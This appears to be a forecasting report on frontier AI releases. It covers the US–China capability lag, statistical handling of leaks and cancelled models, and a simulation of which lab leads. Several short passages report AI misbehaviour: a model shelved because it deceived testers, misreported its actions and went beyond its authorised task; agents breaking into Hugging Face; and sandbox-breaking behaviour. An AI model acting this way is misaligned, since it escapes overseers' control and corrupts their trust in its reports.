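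The count for Mistral stops on 13 August because newer models may not have a score yet. The table doesn't include GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### What small errors do to a lag

Anthropic's lag of 182 days would have been 109 days if Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.03 points higher. That model came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.97, just short of the score it needed to qualify. The next Anthropic model to qualify was Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 0.03 points is less than a day of progress.

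The same thing happens with OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.06. Grok 4 came within 0.15 points after 84 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 0.13 points after 166 days. Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival model to reach o3's score, after 216 days. The catch-up time is therefore 84, 166 or 216 days, depending on how small a gap counts as a tie.

We can't tell from the data which answer is right. The 90% intervals for o3 and Grok 4 both run from 145.3 to 148.5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 46% chance that Grok 4 is at least as capable as o3. Epoch AI had Grok 4 ahead in an earlier edition of the index, by 147.4 to 146.8.

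A model that sets a record is more likely than average to have a score that is too high, which makes the lag look longer. The first rival to match it is also more likely to have had a lucky score, which makes the lag look shorter. A forecaster can at least see how much these errors matter by calculating each lag twice, once for an exact match and once with a margin of one point.

### From the United States to China

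The next table does this for every American record since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in days | With a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 220 | 162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 116 | 116 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 | 204 |
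| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 231 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 243 | 236 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 182 | 175 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 182 | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 217 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 161 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | none yet | more than 161 | more than 161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | none yet | more than 112 | more than 112 |
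| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | none yet | more than 65 | more than 65 |

The ten completed lags average 197 days, or about six and a half months. Applying the one-point margin shortens the lag for o3 by 82 days but lowers the average only to 181 days. Measurement error therefore matters mostly for questions about a single named model.

In its own analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That period includes GPT-4, which Chinese developers took unusually long to match. On the September scores, Qwen2.5-72B was the first Chinese model to match it, after 555 days, or 18 months, which is longer than Epoch's maximum. Alibaba's previous model, Qwen2-72B, had come out three months earlier and fell short by less than a point.

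As with the gaps between records, the estimate should also include the three waits still running. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, does this. Each time a lag ends, the method multiplies the share of targets still unmatched by the fraction that stayed unmatched that day, among targets that had waited at least that long. At 116 days, eleven targets had waited long enough and one of them was matched, so the share falls to 10/11. An unfinished wait counts until its last observed day and then drops out. Including the unfinished waits raises the median lag from 200 to 217 days. The estimate is still rough, because all ten completed lags come from only six Chinese models.

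Epoch AI also compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have lagged by an average of four months and 8 points. In an earlier analysis, with data to about October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and 7 points.

The four-month figure is hard to reconcile with the table, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 286 days to match o3, and Kimi K2.6 took 256 to match GPT-5. Epoch likens the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart. A looser definition of a match may explain the shorter figure. The longer lags are a safer basis for forecasting when an open-weight model will reach a named model's score.

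### Kimi K3 and the direction of counting

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), separates two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago frontier models were as capable as the follower's models are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

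Measured backward on the ECI, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, but Epoch's September score of 157.3 still falls between the same two models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. For the forward measure, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview as the target and estimated its ECI at 161. Anthropic launched that model in April 2026 under its Glasswing project, and the trend in Chinese records reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months later.

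The backward gap also depends heavily on the day it is measured. On 15 July, China's best model was Qwen3.7-Max, and the newest American record it had matched was 239 days old. The next day, the launch of Kimi K3 cut the gap to 161 days. The gap then grew by a day each day, as it does until the follower releases a better model, so measuring it at a launch makes the follower look closer than it usually is. The Korea Times reported that by mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index.

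### Government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the model on a level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability and with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and used the same kind of statistical model as the ECI to combine results from many benchmarks. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

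The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the institute's cyber ranges, which are long simulated attacks. Anthropic had released that model 204 days earlier, so GLM-5.2's lag would be near the seven-month end of the estimate.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a week after its launch and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models and could not manage the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

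In a report translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind. This is the widest range, and it covers nearly every other estimate, so it is little help in choosing between them.

### Why percentages and months disagree

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, voters should prefer Claude about 56% of the time.

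Expressing the gap in Arena ratings as a percentage makes little sense, because the Elo scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gap has closed.

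Percentages on ordinary benchmarks are also misleading because the gap between two models shrinks as both approach full marks, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose a follower stays 7 ECI points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, a constant lag of six months. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the leader scores 89% and the follower 65% when the leader's ECI is 150. A year later they score 99% and 97%, so the gap has fallen from 24 percentage points to 2.

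This may partly explain why Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the gap between Chinese and US models on the LiveBench benchmark had narrowed. It shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in the autumn, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap was larger on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, when the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, 28% fewer than Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

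The lag in months also gets shorter if the leaders speed up and the gap in points stays the same. A 7-point gap equaled a lag of 14 months when the frontier advanced 6 points a year, and equals a lag of 6 months at 14 points a year.

### Is the lag shrinking?

*La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), El Financiero's Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. The magazine had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, which cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude Fable 5. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test is good evidence about price but can't show which model is more capable.

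Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. She attributes much of this commentary to anxiety about losing a race.

The ECI lags support Qian more than Businessweek. The five oldest completed lags in the table average 197 days, and so do the five newest. The newer average is probably too low, because the slow matches from that period haven't happened yet. Measured in points, whether China is catching up depends on the starting date. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the best American model when it came out in January 2025, Qwen3.7-Max was 8 behind in May 2026, and Kimi K3 was 5 behind in July. The gap narrowed quickly after May, but it was still wider in July than when R1 came out.

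**Tuning to benchmarks.** Chinese labs' models may do better on well-known public tests than on unfamiliar work. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In that private test, a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and 36 on PortBench.

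That looks like strong evidence of tuning, but the comparison with Opus 4.8 is less clear. GLM-5.2 trailed it by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one. If we convert the scores to odds to allow for the 100% ceiling, Opus 4.8 leads by a factor of about 2.2 on both tests.

The choice of tests also affected how Kimi K3 compared with its rivals. Moonshot published results from 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered cyber skills. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

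**Distillation** is training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns. Several leading Chinese labs dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

scaling01 proposes an indirect test. American models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, so a lab that learned mainly from their answers should be weakest there. Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench fit this, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 don't, since that model was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

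Followers have other advantages. The leader has already shown which approaches work, and every lab can use the same public benchmarks as targets for reinforcement learning. Google matched GPT-5 in only 103 days, so a lab can follow quickly without copying from a foreign rival. There is also a selection effect, because the followers that get attention are the ones whose risky bets paid off.

Lags based on release dates don't account for models that companies use internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get Fable 5, which has a similar estimated score, until 9 June. That 105-day gap is about half the usual lag between American and Chinese models. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close to the American models only because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger ones. GPT-6 Astra came out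 seven weeks later and scored about 9 points higher than Kimi K3, which supports the argument. Nobody knows how long Chinese labs hold back their own models, so the lag between the two countries' internal models can't be calculated.

Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, after the US tightened its rules on renting them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that reduced access to chips and better defences against distillation could stretch the lag to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla estimated in September for open-weight models. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects chip restrictions to matter less, because Chinese researchers are good at adapting their models to the hardware they can get.

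The nine-month lag is a projection. An Epoch estimate reported by Tom's Hardware puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, a lag no longer than China's average. The case for a longer lag rests on the reported delays and on Fable 5.2's large jump in November. Together they justify putting somewhat more probability on lags above the median of 217 days, but not making nine months the central estimate.

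## Updating the forecast on evidence about a particular lab

A base rate treats a lab's next model like any earlier one. Often there is evidence about the model itself, such as a date from the chief executive or a new name in the lab's software. How far it should move the forecast depends on how much more often such evidence appears before a release than at other times. Bayes' rule gives the size of the step:

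odds after = odds before × P(evidence | release) / P(evidence | no release).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. Evidence that turns up equally often whether or not a release is near has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast. Day counts and probabilities in this section are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

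### Promised and actual dates

The table lists eleven well-known models for which a company, one of its leaders or the press named a date in advance.

| Model | Who named the date | Date named | What happened | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google, Dec 2023 | early 2024 | released 8 Feb 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Anthropic, Jun 2024 | by the end of 2024 | never released | – |
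| Grok 2 | Elon Musk, Jul 2024 | August 2024 | released 13 Aug 2024 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | Elon Musk, Jul 2024 | end of 2024 | released 17 Feb 2025 | 48 |
| Grok 3.5 | Elon Musk, Apr 2025 | the following week | never released | – |
| GPT-5 | Sam Altman, Jun 2025 | summer 2025 | released 7 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | Elon Musk, Jun 2025 | just after 4 July | released 9 Jul 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 5 | Elon Musk, 2025 | end of 2025 | not out by 12 Aug 2026 | more than 224 |
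| DeepSeek V4 | press reports, Jan 2026 | mid-February 2026 | released late Apr 2026 | about 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Sundar Pichai, May 2026 | June 2026 | shelved | – |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal plan | October 2026 | shelved | – |

The median slip is zero among the six models that came out under the promised name, but that doesn't help a forecaster, who doesn't know in advance which models will come out. The median is about ten weeks if we count a model that never appeared as later than all the others, and 48 days if a successor counts as keeping the promise (Grok 4 for Grok 3.5, Gemini 4 Argon for Gemini 3.5 Pro).

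These eleven cases are all famous, so they are not a random sample. Broken promises get more coverage, which makes delays look longer, and "early 2024" and "summer" were easy targets to hit. DeepSeek itself never promised the February date.

Gemini 3.5 Pro is the best-documented failure. MacRumors' *Google I/O 2026 Roundup* (2026) reports that Google was testing the model internally when it held its developer conference on 19 May. TIC's en la Web's *Google prometió Gemini 3.5 Pro para junio* (2026) quotes Pichai telling the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you". On 25 June, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google had delayed the launch to July to collect more feedback from early testers.

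A different reason for the delay emerged three weeks later, when Bloomberg reported that the model was weak at coding. Google had added programming examples to its training data in late June without getting the improvement it wanted, and was now restarting the training process, according to a summary of the report in Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026). InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) reported on 23 July that Google had launched Gemini 3.6 Flash and two smaller models instead. By 11 August, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

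The reasons for the delay were better evidence of when the model would launch than the new dates were. Collecting feedback takes weeks, but a lab that restarts training is probably months from a launch. A forecaster who moved her estimate back a month each time would have been wrong in June, July and August.

### Other signals and how they fail

People remember leaks that came true better than names that led to nothing, so the middle column of this table probably has too many entries.

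| Signal | Cases in which a release followed | Cases in which the awaited model did not come |
|---|---|---|
| New computing cluster | Grok 3, after 168 days | Grok 5, still overdue in August 2026 |
| Name in product code or a cloud catalogue | GPT-6.2 Astra, after 17 days | "Claude Fable 5.5": Fable 5.2 came instead, after 27 days |
| Unannounced test model | GPT-4o, after about 14 days; GPT-4.1, after 11 | Gemini 3.5 Pro |
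| Safety findings before launch | GPT-6 Astra, after 27 days | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Government testing | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| Stock-market filing | Claude Fable 5.2, after 14 days | none |
| Rival's launch | GPT-5.2, after 23 days | Gemini 3.5 Pro |

A new computing cluster makes a bigger model possible but doesn't fix its release date. xAI switched on Colossus, its first large cluster in Memphis, at the start of September 2024 and trained Grok 3 there. Early in 2026, Musk announced that a second cluster, meant for Grok 5, was running, but the model xAI released in August was Grok 4.6. News of a new cluster is useful for forecasting the next six to twelve months but hardly matters for the next four weeks.

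**Names in code.** At the end of October 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, found the label "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics, although the menu still offered only GPT-6 Astra. The label appeared on 19.8% of one account's requests between 26 October and 1 November, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. IT之家's *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026) dated most of the records to 31 October and noted that OpenAI had confirmed neither the model nor a date. The site TestingCatalog, which first reported the label, suspected that OpenAI was sending some users' requests to the new model in the background. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

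The traces of Anthropic's next model were weaker. On 13 October LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many companies' models, automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" after finding the name in the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its maintainers soon removed the entry because they found no confirmation from Azure. On 1 November someone posted a screenshot of a hidden "Mythos 5.5" label in the code of Anthropic's website, and the label was gone the next day. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company may have changed the number late, or 5.5 may be a different model.

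A supposed training checkpoint of the next Mythos, uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as "burner22/numbat", was a fake. Kiến Thức reports that the values in the files could be regenerated from the file names, so they were very probably random numbers. Anyone can upload a file or type a name into a catalogue. Usage records from a company's own system are much harder to fake, although screenshots of them are not.

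A leaked name is also no evidence of how good the model is. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Artificial Analysis index with 62 points, three behind Fable 5.2, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

**Test models.** Labs sometimes put an unreleased model on a public voting site under a false name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which appeared as "gpt2-chatbot" in April 2024, and with GPT-4.1, which developers could try as "Quasar Alpha" a year later. Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared on Arena under its own name in July 2026, but a user who ran one drawing test found it gone after 30 minutes. Labs test in public partly to find out whether a model is good enough to release, and they may find that it isn't.

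**Safety tests.** On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach its highest risk level for cyberattacks (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). The notice confirmed that the model existed and was far enough along to be tested, and it launched 27 days later. Most safety test results are less useful to forecasters because companies publish them on launch day. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic had Fable 5.2's underlying model tested by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, but the article came out after the release.

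**Government vetting.** In the summer of 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body that would test them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement to slow down as of 19 August. Business Today reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released after government checks. Google said it was working with the US government on model testing, according to Webmasto's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro için erteleme kararı alındı*, which covers the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a model that never came out. Vetting may become a required step of known length before every launch, and news that it has begun would then help forecasters predict the release date. So far it mostly adds a delay of unknown length.

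Commercial dates are an unreliable guide to when a lab will launch a model. Anthropic filed for a stock listing on 26 October and launched Fable 5.2 two weeks later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* connects the two events, and a company does have a motive to show its best product before it sells shares. But TIC's en la Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both submitted listing documents by 11 June. Anthropic launched three Fable models while it was preparing to list, and a forecaster could have linked the listing to any of them. Conference dates are also unreliable, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer event.

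**Rivals' launches.** A rival's launch can speed up a flagship model's release only if the model is nearly finished. After Google's Gemini beat OpenAI on benchmarks in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff and resources to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025). GPT-5.2 arrived 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, which is too little time for any lab to develop a flagship from scratch. In November 2026, OpenAI was already serving GPT-6.2 Astra to some users nine days before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, even though Astra looks like a reply to it. Google had no finished flagship to bring forward in July, and by 11 August SemiAnalysis had placed it eighth among the labs on the Artificial Analysis index.

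### One update worked through

Suppose the question on 3 November 2026 is whether OpenAI will release a successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of the month. Astra has been out for 61 days, and OpenAI's previous numbered releases came 56 days apart on average. A constant hazard gives a 38% chance of a release in the remaining 27 days, and a hazard that rises as steeply as the one fitted to ECI records gives 62%. Because OpenAI halted part of its training in September, a prior near the lower end seems right, say 40%, or odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67.

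Now the forecaster reads about "gpt-6.2-astra". She needs two numbers:

- If OpenAI is going to release the model in November, how likely is it that users would have found such a label by now? Many launches come without a leak, so she puts this at 40%.
- If it isn't, how likely is the label anyway? OpenAI could be testing a model for January, or one that it will later drop. She puts this at 8%.

The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.08 = 5. The new odds are 0.67 × 5 = 3.3, which is a probability of 77%.

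Both likelihoods are judgements, and the 8% matters most because nobody counts the labels that weren't followed by a release. At 4% the forecast would be 87%, and at 20% it would be 57%. Forecasters can also easily choose flattering numbers once they know the outcome, so they should write theirs down before looking closely at the leak.

The most common mistake is to update again for every article. TestingCatalog, IT之家 and Kiến Thức all describe the same users' screenshots. If the forecaster applied the likelihood ratio of 5 three times, she would reach 99% on one piece of evidence. Only new information, such as a price list or the model's appearance in OpenAI's official catalogue, justifies another update.

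For Anthropic, the wording of the question mattered more than the size of the update. Suppose the traces had brought the chance of any new Fable model in November to 75%, and the chance that such a model would be called 5.5 to 70%. The probability of a November release named "Fable 5.5" would then be only 0.75 × 0.70, or about 53%. The broader question resolved "yes" on 9 November, but the launch of Fable 5.2 made a "yes" on the narrower question very unlikely.

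### When the awaited model never comes

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify. It calls the decision a rare case of a big developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

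A waiting-time curve like those used for ECI records always climbs to 100%, which amounts to assuming that every model comes out in the end. Cancellation is what statisticians call a competing outcome, because once it happens the release can't. If the daily hazard is *r* for release and *c* for cancellation, and both stay constant, then

P(released by day t) = r/(r + c) × (1 − e^(−(r + c)t)).

The ceiling is now r/(r + c). With *r* at 2% a day and *c* at 0.5%, one model in five never appears. The share in the table of promises is higher, at four in eleven, because some of those cases are famous partly because the model was shelved.

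| Days from now | Released, ignoring cancellation | Released, allowing for it | If still not out, chance the lab has already dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 42% | 18% |
| 60 | 70% | 62% | 41% |
| 120 | 91% | 76% | 79% |

The last column assumes that labs cancel models quietly, as Google seems to have done with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Under that assumption, the longer a lab is silent about a named model, the more likely it is that the lab has abandoned it. This differs from the base rate for the next record by any lab, where a long silence means that a release is probably getting closer.

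Treating cancelled models as censored, like models still awaiting release, assumes they might yet be released and so overstates the next model's chance of release. A forecaster working from past cases should instead use a cumulative incidence curve, the usual remedy, which keeps the cancelled models in the denominator.

When a lab cancels a model, the probability that it will release a new flagship under any name by a given date falls much less than the probability that it will release the cancelled model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon 63 days after SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini 3.5 Pro might have been cancelled.

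### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that the delay to GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI time to strengthen its security and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools.

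The gaps between ECI records were longer around these pauses. Fable 5 held the record for 84 days and GPT-6 Astra for 67, while the four records before them lasted 45 days on average. A two-week pause can't explain all of Fable 5's extra 39 days. With so few gaps, some of the difference may be chance. Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before a stock listing.

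How much a pause delays a model depends on how far along the model is. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it published its post about the pauses, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra 16 days after announcing its own. Both models must have been nearly ready. If the next model still has to go through the halted stage of training, the forecaster should shift the whole waiting-time curve by the length of the pause. If the model is finished, she can mostly ignore the pause, unless the incident behind it also gives the lab a reason to hold the model back.

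General calls for a slowdown were even weaker evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one 58 days before the company launched Fable 5.2. Anthropic states in its listing prospectus that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### From internal use to public release

Labs use their models months before customers can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got Fable 5, which has a similar estimated score.

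A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. When a lab publishes nothing else, the time from cutoff to release gives a rough upper limit on the time from the end of training to release. TecAdmin lists a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 183 days before its release, and June for Fable 5.2, about five months before its release. The limit is rough because a lab may stop collecting text well before training ends.

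Some internal models have no release lag to measure because their developers never meant to sell them. According to Standart, the research model that played the main part in the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. News that a lab has a better model in-house is therefore good evidence about its capability but weaker evidence about its next product.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a chart OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. If that model were released as long after the chart as Fable 5 was after its internal use began, it would come out in early March 2027. OpenAI's average interval of 56 days between numbered models points to 12 January. The March date is probably somewhat late, since OpenAI must have had the model for some time before putting it in a chart.

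### OpenAI's proposal for a common measure of training

The chart comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text. The test uses text that was kept out of training. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages over all *N* tokens:

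log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p.

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027.

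Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers would have to reach a concrete milestone before moving on, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he names no first limit and no date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention in his post or the first press report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

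Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Labs use different test sets and training data, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of the text can't be predicted. Reasoning step by step also makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

That last weakness is serious for anyone forecasting releases. Mowshowitz observes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The best ECI score rose by 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, so a forecaster who followed only perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI attributes the line's steep fall since GPT-5.3 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the chart doesn't correct for a change in how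 OpenAI divides text into tokens, which would distort comparisons with the oldest models.

Microsoft has shown that labs can be compared under special conditions. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are comparable because both companies divide text the same way. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the test set, and other labs would have to agree on a common one.

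If labs published such scores as soon as pre-training ended, forecasters would learn that a stronger model existed months before any label leaked. But a lab whose model had crossed one of the agreed limits would have to hold it back, so the chance of release at any given time would fall to almost zero until the lab met the milestone. Anthropic has published no figures. Mowshowitz suspects that securities law is part of the reason, because the company is in the quiet period after its stock listing until 14 December.

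## Forecasting which lab will lead on a given date

Which lab leads on 31 December depends on what every lab releases by then and how their models score, so a forecast of one lab's next release isn't enough. A simulation combines the separate forecasts by playing out the period many times and counting how often each lab finishes first. Figures in this section without a named source are our own calculations.

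### A simulation with three labs

One run has four steps, and the fifth repeats them:

1. Draw each lab's next release date from its waiting-time curve, counting from the lab's last release.
2. If the date falls on or before the target day, draw the new model's gain over the lab's current best score.
3. Add a measurement error to the new score, because the question will settle on the published score and not on the model's true ability.
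4. Compare the labs' best scores on the target day and record the leader, using the question's own rule for ties.
5. Repeat perhaps 10,000 times. Each lab's share of the wins is its probability of leading.

This example uses three imaginary labs, invented inputs and a target date 60 days away. A new model gains 2, 4 or 6 points with equal probability. Its published score is correct half the time, one point too low a quarter of the time, and one point too high a quarter of the time. No lab has time for two releases. The table shows the inputs and one possible run.

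| Lab | Best score today | Chance of a release in 60 days | Release day drawn | Gain | Error | Score on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30% | 95 | – | – | 60 |
| B | 58 | 60% | 41 | +4 | −1 | 61 |
| C | 56 | 80% | 22 | +6 | 0 | 62 |

Lab C wins this run. The example is small enough to work out every combination exactly, which gives the results that a very long simulation would approach:

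| Leader on day 60 | If ties go to A, then B, then C | If ties go to C, then B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 40% |
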